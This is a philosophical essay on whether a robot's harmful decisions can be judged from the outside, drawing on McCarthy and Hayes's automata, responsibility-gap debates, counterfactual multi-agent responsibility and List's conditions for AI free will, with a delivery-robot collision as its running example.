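# Judging a robot's decisions from the outside, as we judge people

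## What it means to judge a machine from the outside

Judging a machine from the outside means assessing what it did from its situation, its inputs and its outputs, without looking at how it works. If a human courier turned a corner on a pavement and knocked someone down, bystanders would ask whether he was pushed, whether he could have known anyone was there, whether he had another way to go or time to stop, and whether he would have stopped if somebody had shouted. They could make progress on these questions without looking inside his head. If a delivery robot did the same thing, they could start on the same questions without its source code.

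People ask such questions because the answers can excuse someone. The philosopher Strawson's 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment* sorts excuses into two groups. Those in the first group, such as "He was pushed", "He didn't know" and "They left him no alternative", give the injured person a reason to see the injury differently, but still treat the man who caused it as a fully responsible agent. Those in the second, such as "He's only a child", give a reason to see the agent himself differently, as someone to manage or train rather than resent. For an adult courier, excuses of the first kind usually settle the matter, because everyone assumes he is an appropriate target for blame. Nobody can assume this about a robot. If an investigator finds that nothing pushed the robot and that it had room to stop, the finding rules out excuses that the robot would need only if it were an appropriate target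 for blame.

The *decision mechanism* of a machine, often called its control algorithm, is the part that turns sensor readings and instructions into action. *Black-box assessment* means judging this mechanism only by its situation, inputs and outputs. *Inspection* means examining the mechanism itself, including its code, any neural network weights, its logs and its internal states. *External factors* are anything outside the mechanism that bears on the decision, such as the available options, information, threats and physical limits. For the robot, these might include wet paving, a van that blocks its view, or a top speed that its owner chose. A worn brake pad is also an external factor because, although it is inside the casing, it is outside the mechanism that issues the command to brake.

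### Changing the output and changing the input

"Could the robot have done otherwise?" combines two questions. The first is what would have happened if the robot had issued a different command in the same situation. The second is whether the same mechanism would have issued a different command if it had received different input.

Some invented numbers help. The robot travels at 2 metres per second, and its brakes take 2 metres per second off its speed every second. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, which comes to 1 metre. If the person stepped out 3 metres ahead, braking at once would have left plenty of room. If the person stepped out 60 centimetres ahead and there was no space to swerve, no command would have prevented contact, although braking would have cut the speed at impact to about 1.3 metres per second. None of this refers to the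 robot's program. It takes the speed, the brakes and the width of the pavement. (John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes gave this sense of what a machine "can" do a formal definition in 1969.)

Changing the input requires a different procedure. The investigator puts the robot back on the pavement with a dummy, adds a shout, a brighter jacket or an earlier sighting, and watches whether it brakes. The investigator doesn't need to look inside the robot, but does need the robot or a faithful copy, in the state it was in on the day of the accident. That last requirement is difficult to meet if the robot has kept learning since then.

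Let *x* be the input, *f* the robot's mechanism and *s* the situation. The robot issues the command *f*(*x*), which leads to the result *g*(*s*, *f*(*x*)). To test a change in output, an investigator checks whether some available command *y* makes *g*(*s*, *y*) harmless, which requires no knowledge of *f*. Testing a change in input means checking whether some other input *x*′ gives an *f*(*x*′) that differs from *f*(*x*). An investigator who doesn't look inside the mechanism can do this only by trying inputs.

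Whether a robot could have stopped is a separate question from whether a warning would have made it stop. Suppose one robot has 3 metres in which to stop but no rule that links pedestrians to braking. It could have stopped, but no shout would have made it do so, and the fault lies in its mechanism. Another robot braked at every warning in the trials but met its victim at 60 centimetres, too close to stop. Any fault in that case lies in the speed or the route, and so with whoever chose them.

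### Three reasons for leaving the box closed

People who defend judging a machine from the outside give three different reasons for using dummies even when engineers can read the code.

One reason to judge a machine from the outside is that investigators cannot get access to its workings or cannot interpret them. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) contrasts expert systems, which store rules as explicit statements that a person can check and correct, with neural networks, which spread what they have learned over many connection weights. Matthias writes that one can give a network test patterns and observe the output, but cannot look up the stored information or see what is missing from it. A footnote adds that people have the same trouble with one another. Ownership can also restrict access. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes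 American judges who relied on risk scores for defendants without fully understanding the calculation, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. In both cases the limit is on what investigators can see or understand, so this reason no longer applies once a court orders disclosure or somebody works out how to read the weights.

A second answer is that outside evidence is enough for the purpose. Danaher's *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* defends a version of this called "ethical behaviourism", which concerns whether people owe a robot anything, not whether a robot can deserve blame. Danaher allows that an inner property such as sentience may be what ultimately grounds a duty. But people can only infer that property in another being from what they observe, so if a robot consistently behaves much as a being with moral status does, that is enough to justify treating it as having that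 status. (Danaher counts recordable brain activity as behaviour, so his outside evidence includes much more than black-box assessment does.) Anyone applying this view to the robot on the pavement has to say what the evidence is meant to settle. Fifty runs with a dummy may be enough to decide whether to take the robot off the street, but no number of runs would establish what its makers knew when they sold it.

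The strongest view is that nothing inside the machine could matter to the verdict. Danaher distinguishes his own view from that of philosophers like Gilbert Ryle, who held that a statement about a belief was shorthand for statements about behaviour. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, find the clearest example of the strongest view about moral agency in Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders. Floridi and Sanders require only that an entity interact with its environment, be able to change itself without immediate outside influence, and adapt how it changes itself in response to what happens. Deborah Johnson takes the opposing side and requires beliefs and desires that directly cause the act.

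These claims differ in strength, and an argument for a weaker one does not establish a stronger one. Being unable to inspect a robot's mechanism does not improve the evidence available from outside. If a lorry crushes the robot and the only footage is a blurred video, the investigator cannot examine the mechanism and also has poor evidence of what the robot did. Nor does good outside evidence make the mechanism irrelevant, just as a doctor who recognises measles by the rash has not shown that the virus is irrelevant.

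Behdadi and Munthe's review of the debate describes two responses to the fact that nobody observes another's mental states directly. Floridi and Sanders conclude that the concept of moral agency should not include mental states. The philosopher Linda Johansson concludes only that people should treat whatever shows the usual signs of mental states *as if* it had them. Her proposal fits the difficulty of observing mental states just as well and leaves the concept unchanged, so that difficulty cannot be a reason to choose one proposal over the other.

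Danaher's wording can obscure the difference between saying that behaviour is sufficient evidence and saying that inner states are irrelevant. He writes that what goes on "on the inside" does not matter ethically, but he explains that he means this as a claim about evidence. *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020), a critique, takes the strongest version of the theory to rest on inference to the best explanation. If that is right, behaviour is something to explain, and rival explanations have to be considered. A robot may wince because its engineers thought customers would like it, and the evidence for that would be in the design documents. Søvik (2022), in *How a non-conscious robot could be an agent*, objects more directly that how people should relate to machines depends on what is best justified as true about them, so uncertainty about internal states is no reason to stop investigating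 them. He still thinks a robot without consciousness could bear a large degree of responsibility, and that it would do so because of its internal organisation.

The claim that outside evidence is enough is the useful one for investigating a harm. It can be true even if the machine's inner workings matter and can be examined. But the investigator has to show that outside evidence is enough separately for each thing they want to establish.

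### What responsibility requires

An agent is morally responsible for something when it is appropriate to blame or praise the agent for it, which requires more than having caused it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts share three conditions. The agent must be causally connected to the outcome and have some control over events. The agent must know enough to consider the consequences. The agent must also be free to choose, and not wholly at the mercy of outside forces.

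The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, shows how a person can meet one of these conditions without meeting another. In the 1980s it massively overdosed six patients and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part, so many people contributed to the harm and it was hard to attribute it to any one of them (philosophers call this the problem of "many hands"). One operator testified that she had grown used to cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She was part of the causal chain, but her knowledge was poor, partly because of the machine's design.

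Christian List and Philip Pettit, who work on whether groups can be agents, set a more demanding test. It requires a choice that involves good or bad, the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and the control to choose between them. Dai's *Beyond Personhood* (2024) applies this test to AI. We can describe a machine as an agent by treating it as a black box that converts observations into actions, but Dai argues that other claims about human agency do not apply to a machine just because it fits this description. Dai particularly doubts that AI has the required control, since a system that represents a moral judgement may still be unable to act on it.

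Control raises an old worry about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. A robot that runs a fixed program from a fixed state issues the same command every time. If freedom requires more than one possible future, the robot is not free, and the courier may not be either, because determinism would apply to him too. *Compatibilism* is the view that free will is compatible with determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) traces the classical form of this view to Hobbes. In that form, a person is free when nothing stops him from doing what he wants, and the standard case of unfreedom is compulsion from outside. Whether someone pushed the courier therefore matters a great deal, but determinism alone does not excuse him or anyone else.

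Classical compatibilists also took "could have done otherwise" to mean that the agent would have acted otherwise had she wanted to. According to the encyclopedia, this analysis failed, as the case of Danielle shows. She is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond-haired dog. Her father, unaware of this, offers her a choice of two puppies, one blond and one black, and she happily takes the black one. She would have picked up the blond one had she wanted to, so the analysis counts her as able to do so, even though she could not have wanted to.

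The robot that had 3 metres in which to stop is Danielle's counterpart. It would have stopped if its mechanism had issued the command to brake, but nothing in the mechanism links pedestrians to that command. If we change only the output, we therefore credit the robot with an ability to stop that lies only in its brakes. Changing the input reveals the problem, because the robot keeps going despite shouts and bright jackets. But these trials show only that none of the inputs we tried made a difference. We have to inspect the mechanism to show that no input ever would.

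Compatibilism remains contested. Some later compatibilists, including Harry Frankfurt, deny that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, while Søvik holds that free will requires indeterminism. If Søvik is right, black-box assessment is of little use, because a robot that behaves differently on identical runs may only be using a pseudo-random number generator, which is as deterministic as the rest of its program.

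For those who accept the compatibilist idea of control, outside evidence bears on the conditions as follows.

| Outside evidence | Condition it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the event: positions, timings, contact | Causal contribution | Whose earlier choices put the robot there |
| Changed outputs | Causal contribution; control, so far as it needs an alternative | Whether anything would have prompted the other command |
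| Information that reached the machine | Knowledge | Whether the mechanism used it |
| Changed inputs | Knowledge, so far as information made a difference; control, as sensitivity to warnings | Why the output changed, and what untried inputs would do |
| Pushes, threats and physical limits | Control, as freedom from compulsion | Who imposed the limits |

Outside evidence is weakest for knowledge. A robot that brakes for a pedestrian has used information about the pedestrian. But List and Pettit ask for understanding, which here means grasping the collision as something bad, and a braking test is far from enough to show that.

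### The responsibility gap

If the robot fails these conditions, we naturally look to the people behind it. Matthias argued that with learning machines, this can fail too. Ordinarily, an operating manual transfers control from manufacturer to operator. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible himself, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that rewrites its own rules in use upsets this division. Matthias imagined an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that experiments with its gait, learns that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a small child. Nobody programmed it to gallop, and the parents did not ask it to. Matthias used the term *responsibility gap* for the growing class of machine actions over which no person has enough control to take responsibility, but this gap does not make the machine itself responsible.

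The width of the gap depends on what people must be able to foresee. Matthias considered statistical knowledge, such as the share of lifts that run close to their best performance, but set it aside because it cannot guarantee that a particular error won't occur. Legal responsibility does not require such a guarantee. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that responsibility for the failure of machines depends on whether the risks were foreseeable and on the precautions taken against them. Statistics are directly relevant to that standard. A company that sells a self-modifying running toy to families can foresee that some of its toys will run into children without being able to predict a particular collision. Matthias partly concedes this in another footnote, where he allows that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warning of their dangers.

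Others doubt that there is a single responsibility gap. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that it reduces to the problem of many hands and to collective agency, as in the Therac-25 case. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) finds the concept defective and splits it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". These proposals would lead an investigator to look for different things. If the problem is many hands, the investigator needs an account of who contributed what. If it is foresight, black-box assessment can help. Running thirty of the robot dogs in furnished rooms for a month would show whether they start galloping, and so whether the maker could have found out. The investigator would have to check the maker's own files to learn whether it ran such a trial and what it did with the result.

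## McCarthy and Hayes's automata: what a machine could have done

Even when a robot's fixed program allows it only one command, an engineer will say that it could have issued another. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, defined "can" so that both statements are true. They did this because they wanted an intelligent program to decide what to do as people often do, by comparing the results of the actions open to it. The program would have to recognise that it had alternatives "without denying that it is a deterministic machine".

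McCarthy and Hayes treat the world as a set of connected automata, simple machines that change state in steps. An automaton's next state depends on its present state and the signals it receives, and the signals it sends depend on its present state. A person in a room might be one automaton and the surroundings another. The starting states and any signals from outside the system determine everything that happens afterwards.

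To find out what one automaton, *p*, can do, McCarthy and Hayes replace the lines that carry its signals to the rest of the system with input lines that we can set however we like. The other automata keep running by their own rules. If some sequence of settings eventually produces a condition, then *p* can bring that condition about, whatever signals it would really have sent.

### Three automata

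Their worked example has three automata, which have states *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ and send the signals *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃. Automata 1 and 3 send signals to automaton 2, which sends one to automaton 1.

- *a*₁(*t* + 1) = *a*₁(*t*) + *s*₂(*t*)
- *a*₂(*t* + 1) = *a*₂(*t*) + *s*₁(*t*) + 2*s*₃(*t*)
- *a*₃(*t* + 1) = 0 if *a*₃(*t*) = 0, and otherwise *a*₃(*t*) + 1
- *s*₁(*t*) = 2 if *a*₁(*t*) = 0, and otherwise 1
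- *s*₂(*t*) = 1
- *s*₃(*t*) = 0 if *a*₃(*t*) = 0, and otherwise 1

If all three start in state 0, the system runs like this:

| Time | *a*₁ | *a*₂ | *a*₃ | *s*₁ | *s*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Automaton 2 is never in state 1. It jumps from 0 to 2, and nothing in the equations can bring it back down.

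Now cut the line from automaton 1 and send a 1 at time 0 instead of a 2. Automaton 2 moves to 0 + 1 + 0, which is state 1. So automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1, although it never will. Cutting the line from automaton 3 achieves nothing of the kind. Automaton 1 still sends its 2, so at time 1 automaton 2 is in state 2 if we send a 0 on automaton 3's line, and in state 4 if we send a 1. Either way it has passed state 1 for good. (McCarthy (2000) reworked the example and wrote "state 1" at this point in his explanation, but the equations give 2.)

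"Automaton 1 can do it" and "automaton 1 won't do it" are both true, because the first describes the system with one line cut and the second describes it with its lines intact. This is how a deterministic machine has alternatives. McCarthy later summed up the idea as "I can, but I won't", which he credited to his daughter at the age of four.

McCarthy and Hayes add that a program still deciding has not yet computed what it will do, so it can reasonably treat as possible anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve. The definition itself doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance. McCarthy imagines superhuman Martians who predict a chess program's move by following its electronics, while a human opponent can only rule out disastrous moves. (Christian List's account of alternatives also depends on the level at which we describe an agent.) Even those Martians would have to agree that automaton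 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1.

The same cut also defines cause. We can say that *p* caused a condition if changing *p*'s output would have prevented it. Automaton 1 caused automaton 2 to be in state 2 at time 1, because a different signal from automaton 1 would have put automaton 2 in state 1. Automaton 3 is also a cause, because it sent a 0, and a 1 would have put automaton 2 in state 4. By the same reasoning, a passer-by who could have pulled the pedestrian out of the robot's way is a cause of the collision, but that alone does not make the passer-by blameworthy.

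### The place and the automaton

Suppose we replace automaton 1 with a device that sends a 2 at every step. Nothing could make this device send a 1. It still "can" put automaton 2 in state 1, because the test removes the device and its result depends only on what the device's line connects to. McCarthy and Hayes themselves point out that what an automaton can do depends on its place in the system and not on the automaton.

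McCarthy and Hayes extend their definition of *can* to systems that receive signals from outside, and they offer two versions. Suppose the delivery robot is too close to stop but has room to swerve, and a pedestrian may step out from either side. Under *can*ₐ, one fixed series of outputs has to work whatever signals arrive. No fixed swerve works for both sides, so in this sense the robot cannot avoid the pedestrian. Under *can*ᵦ, the outputs may depend on the signals, and the robot can do something if some automaton in its place would succeed. If the camera signal shows which side the pedestrian is on, a suitable controller would swerve away from her, so the robot can avoid her even if its actual controller ignores the camera. In 1969 McCarthy and Hayes did not know which version was better, and by 2000 McCarthy expected both to be useful.

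The robot with 3 metres to stop and no rule about pedestrians is like the device that only sends 2s, so an investigator who gets a "yes" under either version learns nothing about the robot's controller.

### Where to make the cut

McCarthy and Hayes admit it is odd to say that what a person can do depends on his position rather than his characteristics. To make it less odd, they divide the person into several automata and try dividing him in different places. If we divide him at the joints, we can choose any joint movements we like. This gives a sensible answer to whether a man can fit through a given hole, but it also means that he can jump over a building or run at top speed for an hour, because some sequence of joint movements would do it.

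If we cut further in, where nerve signals pass to the muscles, the muscles are outside the cut, so their limits restrict what the man can do. He can no longer jump over the building, but he can still ride a unicycle, even if he hasn't learned to, because the right nerve signals would keep him upright.

McCarthy and Hayes go further and imagine an "organ of will" that makes decisions and passes them to the main part of the brain, which holds the man's knowledge. If we cut between the two, the man cannot dial the President's secret telephone number, because he doesn't know it, although he can dial that particular string of digits. McCarthy later said that the organ has no precise definition and presumably matches no specific part of the brain. Even this cut does not cover the case of a man who says he cannot leave without saying goodbye because it would hurt a child's feelings.

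We could keep narrowing the notion of "can" until a person can do only what he actually does, and the word would then have no use. McCarthy and Hayes conclude that there is no single best notion of "can", and that each of these notions is useful in some circumstances. McCarthy still held this view in *Free will and determinism* (1984), a letter to the computer scientist Don Perlis. He conceded there that the 1969 paper had not made clear enough how many different systems of automata we need to explain the ordinary uses of the word.

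For the delivery robot, the choice of cut can change who looks responsible. The stopping distance of 1 metre assumes a cut between the controller and the brakes, so weak brakes limit what the robot could have done. If we cut at the wheels instead, the robot could have stopped as fast as its tyres allowed, and its weak brakes become part of what went wrong. Or suppose that one part of the program sets rules, such as "stop for pedestrians", and another part applies them to the camera image and mistook the pedestrian for a shadow. If we cut between these parts, no rule about pedestrians would have helped, and we should look at the camera software. An investigator can work out the consequences of the first two cuts by measuring the brakes and tyres. To cut inside the program, the investigator has to know its parts, which requires inspecting it or at least reading the design documents.

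If what a machine could have done depends on how we divide a system into parts, an interested party might choose whichever division suits it. McCarthy and Hayes illustrate the problem with two Martians watching a meeting. The first divides the room into people, as we do. The second treats all the heads as one automaton and all the bodies as another, and so gets different answers about who can do what. The first Martian can argue that each head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads. His argument is strongest when the meeting ends, because the heads stop interacting with one another but go on interacting with their bodies.

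McCarthy and Hayes also sketch a mathematical version, in which an automaton with *k* states and no inputs is rewritten as two automata, with *m* and *n* states, that send signals to each other. We can do this by placing the *k* states in a grid, where each row is a state of one part and each column a state of the other. There are a great many ways to fill the grid, but few automata can be split so that the parts exchange only a small number of different signals. If an automaton can be split this way, it is therefore very unlikely that a second, different split would also work. McCarthy and Hayes do not work out the count in detail, but they infer that our usual division of the world into people and things almost certainly has a unique, objective and usually preferred status.

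This is a good argument against grouping all the heads together, but it helps less with the robot. The count keeps *m* and *n* fixed, so we can't use it to decide whether to divide the system at the brakes or inside the program, which would give parts of different sizes. Some machines also resemble the odd Martian's picture. If a single server plans the routes of forty delivery robots, the "heads" never stop interacting, and by McCarthy and Hayes's own test it makes sense to treat the planning for all forty as one automaton.

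### The yellow light

Research on groups of artificial agents now uses a similar idea of ability to define responsibility. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) call an agent *counterfactually responsible* for a bad outcome if the outcome happened and the agent had an action that would have prevented it whatever the other agents did. If the agents act in order, earlier actions stay fixed and later ones may vary, so agent *i* is responsible only if some action *v*ᵢ would have avoided the harm for every possible choice of *v*ᵢ₊₁ to *v*ₙ. Jiang and Naumov take the underlying principle, that a person is responsible only if he could have done otherwise, from a paper in which Frankfurt argued against it.

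Jiang and Naumov use the example of a crash that involved Naumov's uncle. As he approached a junction, the light turned yellow and he braked. A lorry hit him from behind and pushed his car through the junction. The crash broke his neck, but he recovered. Jiang and Naumov assume that the lorry was too heavy to stop in time, which gives four possible combinations.

| | Lorry driver brakes | Lorry driver continues |
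|---|---|---|
| Uncle brakes | Collision | Collision |
| Uncle continues | No collision | No collision |

The uncle is responsible for the collision and the lorry driver is not, because only the uncle could have guaranteed that it didn't happen. He could have done so by driving on.

This follows from the table, but the table starts when the light turns yellow. Suppose both vehicles were travelling at 15 metres per second, the car slowed by 6 metres per second every second and the lorry by 4, and the lorry driver took a second to react. The car would have stopped in about 19 metres and the lorry in about 43, so the lorry driver needed a gap of a little over 24 metres. If he was following at 10 metres, he could not have stopped in time once the uncle braked, but he could have dropped back a minute earlier.

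Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, use a definition that can take this into account. An agent is responsible if, at some point on the path that led to the harm, it had a strategy that would have avoided it. If we add an earlier choice between keeping a distance and following closely, the lorry driver could have avoided the harm by keeping back and braking when the car braked. He is now responsible, and so is the uncle, who could still have driven on. Jiang and Naumov call this "diffusion of responsibility" and consider it undesirable, because each party can blame the other. Here, holding both responsible seems closer to the truth than clearing the lorry driver.

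An example in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy* (McCarthy, 2006) has the same feature. A driver ticketed for overtaking recklessly on a hill says he couldn't drop back once he had started, because someone was right behind him. That may be true, but he didn't have to start overtaking.

The case against the uncle also depends on what he knew, which the table leaves out. He may not have known that the lorry was there. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) describe Bob, who has to draw one of two straws from Alice's hand and can't tell which will give him the result he wants. It would be unfair to blame him for picking the wrong one. They therefore require an agent to have a strategy for preventing the outcome and to know what that strategy is. Similarly, someone can be able to dial the President's number without knowing what it is. Jiang and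 Naumov remark that the uncle, a nuclear physicist, must have known that the lorry had far more inertia than his car. He would also have had to know how close it was.

The table also leaves out cross traffic. If a car on the side road might have pulled out early, driving on would have guaranteed only that the lorry didn't hit him. He is then responsible if the harm is defined as "a collision with the lorry", but nobody is if it is defined as "any collision". Mohsen and Naumov recognise this difficulty in an example with three factories, each of which must dump its waste in one of two lakes. The fish die in any lake that receives two loads. A factory can guarantee that one particular lake is safe by using the other, but when all three act at once, none can guarantee that both lakes are safe.

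The demand for a guarantee causes a different problem when several people have to cooperate. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if a board and the governor both support it. Suppose the board refuses, the governor would have agreed, and the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent. Under Jiang and Naumov's definition, the board is not responsible, because it could not guarantee that the governor would agree. McCarthy and Hayes would cut only the board's line and leave the governor as he is, so on their definition the board could have saved the prisoner. That seems the better answer, but it requires knowing how the governor would have decided, whereas an investigator can apply Jiang and Naumov's definition without knowing how anybody's decision mechanism works.

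Another response is to give up the all-or-nothing verdict. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) consider two self-driving cars that approach a junction in snow and crash because neither brakes. If they had braked, car 1 would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6. Neither could have guaranteed safety, so on the strict definition neither is responsible.

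Mu and Najib instead measure how much each car's failure to brake raises the chance of a crash, averaged over whether the other car brakes. Car 1's failure raises the chance from 0.12 to 0.6 if car 2 brakes and from 0.2 to 1 if it doesn't, an average increase of 0.64. The same calculation gives 0.24 for car 2. Car 1 has the larger share because it was better able to stop.

They do not offer this as a theory of moral responsibility, and there is good reason for caution. If car 1's owner had fitted tyres that left it as likely to slide as car 2, its share would have fallen from 0.64 to 0.32. The lorry driver likewise reduces his share by following too closely, because that removes his ability to prevent the crash. Any test that bases responsibility on what an agent could do at the last moment must also consider the earlier choices that limited its options.

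### Comparing the consequences

An agent can pass all of these tests of ability without ever having considered an alternative. In 2000 McCarthy distinguished what an agent can achieve, which depends on its surroundings, from its knowledge of what it can achieve, which depends on its internal structure. *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2005) made internal structure part of the definition of free will. The agent must work out its possible actions and their consequences, and then take the action whose consequences it prefers, though this whole process can be deterministic. Given two actions, *a*₁ and *a*₂, in situation *s*, it takes *a*₁ if it prefers Result(*a*₁, *s*) to Result(*a*₂, *s*), and otherwise takes *a*₂. McCarthy's simplest example is "greedy John", who can end up with either 2 million dollars or 1 million and prefers to have more.

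Deciding whether to push through some bushes by weighing the risk to one's eyes is an exercise of free will in this sense, but blinking is not. A delivery robot that brakes because a sensor trips a switch therefore lacks free will, while one that predicts the results of braking and swerving and chooses the better has a little. The two robots might do the same thing in every trial with a dummy. McCarthy accepts this possibility and points out that a noughts-and-crosses program could look up every move in a table and play just like a program that compares its options. It would still lack free will, because free will depends on a system's structure "and not just on its behavior".

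Finding this structure in a robot would not show that anyone should blame it. In the 1984 letter, McCarthy separated the question of what a robot can do from questions of praise and blame. He wrote that a child might call a robot bad for kicking her cat without having any opinion on whether to punish it or debug it. In 2005 he thought that praise and blame required more structure, such as a notion of good and bad outcomes, and he was unsure whether praising or blaming a robot would always be artificial.

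He did think that an experiment might reveal whether an animal compares consequences. He proposed having an ape move a lever to push a prize off a shelf to the left or the right. The prize bounces off six baffles and ends up with either the ape or a rival. The experimenter can set each baffle in two ways, which makes 64 arrangements. If the ape trains on 32 of them and then succeeds on the other 32 without further trial and error, we can reasonably conclude that it can predict where the prize will go. The experimenter has to know which arrangements the ape has already seen. A robot with all 64 answers in memory would also pass, so testing a robot this way would require a record of its programming and training.

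## The chess computer and the lookup table: is it an agent?

People who play against a chess computer soon start saying that it wants to control the centre, or that it hasn't noticed the threat to its rook. They are treating it as an agent, something that acts on information to pursue its goals, although they have seen only its moves. To judge whether the moves justify this, we need to know what would make these people wrong.

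### Predicting the next move

The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term *intentional stance* for explaining and predicting a system's behavior by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. Suppose a pawn attacks a chess computer's queen. An engineer could predict the reply by following the currents in the chips or by reading the program. The human opponent instead assumes that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and so predicts that it will move the queen. In 2009, Dennett defined an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance." A chess computer easily meets this definition, and the opponent could be wrong to call it an intentional system only if her predictions failed.

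These predictions do sometimes fail. A program that looks three moves ahead will walk into a trap that closes on the fourth. Its opponent can improve her predictions by ascribing less to it, for example by saying that it doesn't know about traps that deep. But she is then adjusting the beliefs to fit the moves, and someone who does that freely enough can find beliefs to fit anything.

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, proposed rules that limit this. Ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or repair or improve it. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible, change sensibly as information arrives, and account for what the machine does given its goals. We should also ascribe as few as we can,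 and none to a stone that just sits there. McCarthy thought that Dennett had credited chess programs with too much. Their beliefs nearly always concerned particular positions, and in 1979 no program could represent the general idea that a backward pawn gives the opponent something to put pressure on.

McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat. He ascribes to it the goal that the room should be OK and three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He admits that nobody needs these to understand a thermostat, but they can help when something breaks. When the upstairs of his own house grew too hot, he could ask whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat wrongly believed the water was cold. Neither did; a stuck valve had kept a controller from shutting off the hot water. Asking about beliefs helped to distinguish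 a fault in the decision mechanism from an external cause.

McCarthy defends describing a program in mental terms even when we have its complete listing. We may be unable to observe its state at a given moment, simulating it may be a billion times too slow, and any finite number of simulations may fail to give us the general statement we want about its behaviour. So knowing a chess computer's code doesn't make it a mistake to say that it wants to protect its queen.

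A quite different set of beliefs and goals is unlikely to fit the same moves equally well if we have seen enough of them. McCarthy compares the problem to solving a cryptogram. We never prove that our solution is the only one, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. A thermostat's behaviour is like a very short message, and McCarthy couldn't decide whether to give it his three beliefs or just two, one about what the temperature is and one about what it should be. Fifty games of chess give us much more to fit, and it would be hard to explain fifty wins by supposing that the computer wanted to lose.

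### Choosing what to record

Floridi and Sanders argued in 2004 that whether something is an agent depends on the *level of abstraction*, the set of observables, or recorded features, that we choose to describe it by. Their conditions for agency include adapting to what happens.

Suppose a chess computer drops any opening with which it has lost three times. If we record only one game, we see it respond to its opponent but never adapt. Over a hundred games, we see it change its openings in response to its results, and it looks much more like an agent. If we also record its list of openings and the rule for deleting them, the change looks like one more step in a fixed routine.

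As with McCarthy and Hayes's choice of where to divide the system, an interested party could pick the description that helps its case. A manufacturer that wanted its product to be blamed would record whatever made the product look independent. The purpose of the inquiry can settle some of these disputes. Someone preparing to play the computer next week needs the hundred games, and a programmer who wants to change how it learns needs the rule. But knowing the purpose doesn't settle whether someone who has read the rule should take back what she concluded from the games.

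### List's three conditions

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) gives three conditions for free will, one of which is agency. The system must be an *intentional agent*, which acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have *alternative possibilities*, meaning different actions it could take. It must also have *causal control*, meaning its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. List considers free will necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, because responsibility also requires moral understanding.

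List applies the same conditions to people and machines. Dennett had pointed out that a person consists of about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. List argues that if mindless parts don't rule out free will in people, they don't rule it out in a computer.

List finds alternatives in a deterministic machine by describing it in less detail. Suppose a chess program chooses between two equally good moves by the last digit of its clock. Only one move is possible given the position, the program's aim and the digit, but either is possible given just the position and the aim. List holds that the less detailed description is the relevant one for choice, because we use it when we explain what agents do. He adds that when we explain an agent's behavior by its beliefs and goals, we already assume that it had several options, evaluated them and chose one. For List, whether the computer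 has alternatives depends largely on whether this kind of explanation is a good one.

If the computer's aim to win causally controls its decision to save its queen, it would not have saved the queen without that aim, and with that aim it would also do so in similar positions. We can easily check similar positions with a black-box assessment. To check what happens without the aim, we would have to set the program to lose as fast as possible, and if it has no such setting, somebody would have to open the program up and change the code.

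List disagrees with Dennett about what a successful prediction shows. For Dennett, at least in some of his writings, being predictable in this way is what makes something an intentional system. List treats it as evidence of a real capacity, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. So the chess player could be wrong even if all her predictions succeed. List also requires alternatives, which Dennett sometimes thought unnecessary. Dennett's example was Martin Luther, who allegedly said that he could "do no other" when he refused to take back his criticism of the Church. List replies that Luther could have taken it back, but only by abandoning his values.

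### The rival explanation

List raises a problem for his own checklist. A chess computer considers every legal move and plays the one that its objective function scores highest, which sounds like choice. But we can also describe it, without options or goals, as a system whose states are board positions and whose rule takes each position to the next. List thinks this description explains the computer's behaviour about equally well. He concludes that we should not attribute free will to the chess computer, because we should do so only when treating a system as a choosing agent explains its behaviour clearly better. With people it often does, and List thinks the same could be true of an AI system too complex for us to explain in any other practical way.

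List's answer works for the thermostat, because the rule "on below 19 degrees, off above 21" is all we need and ascribing beliefs adds nothing. It is much less convincing for the chess computer. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions, so nobody can write the rule out position by position. We can state it briefly by saying that the computer plays whichever move scores highest, but this brings back the score we wanted to call its goal. List mentions this objection in a footnote but keeps his verdict.

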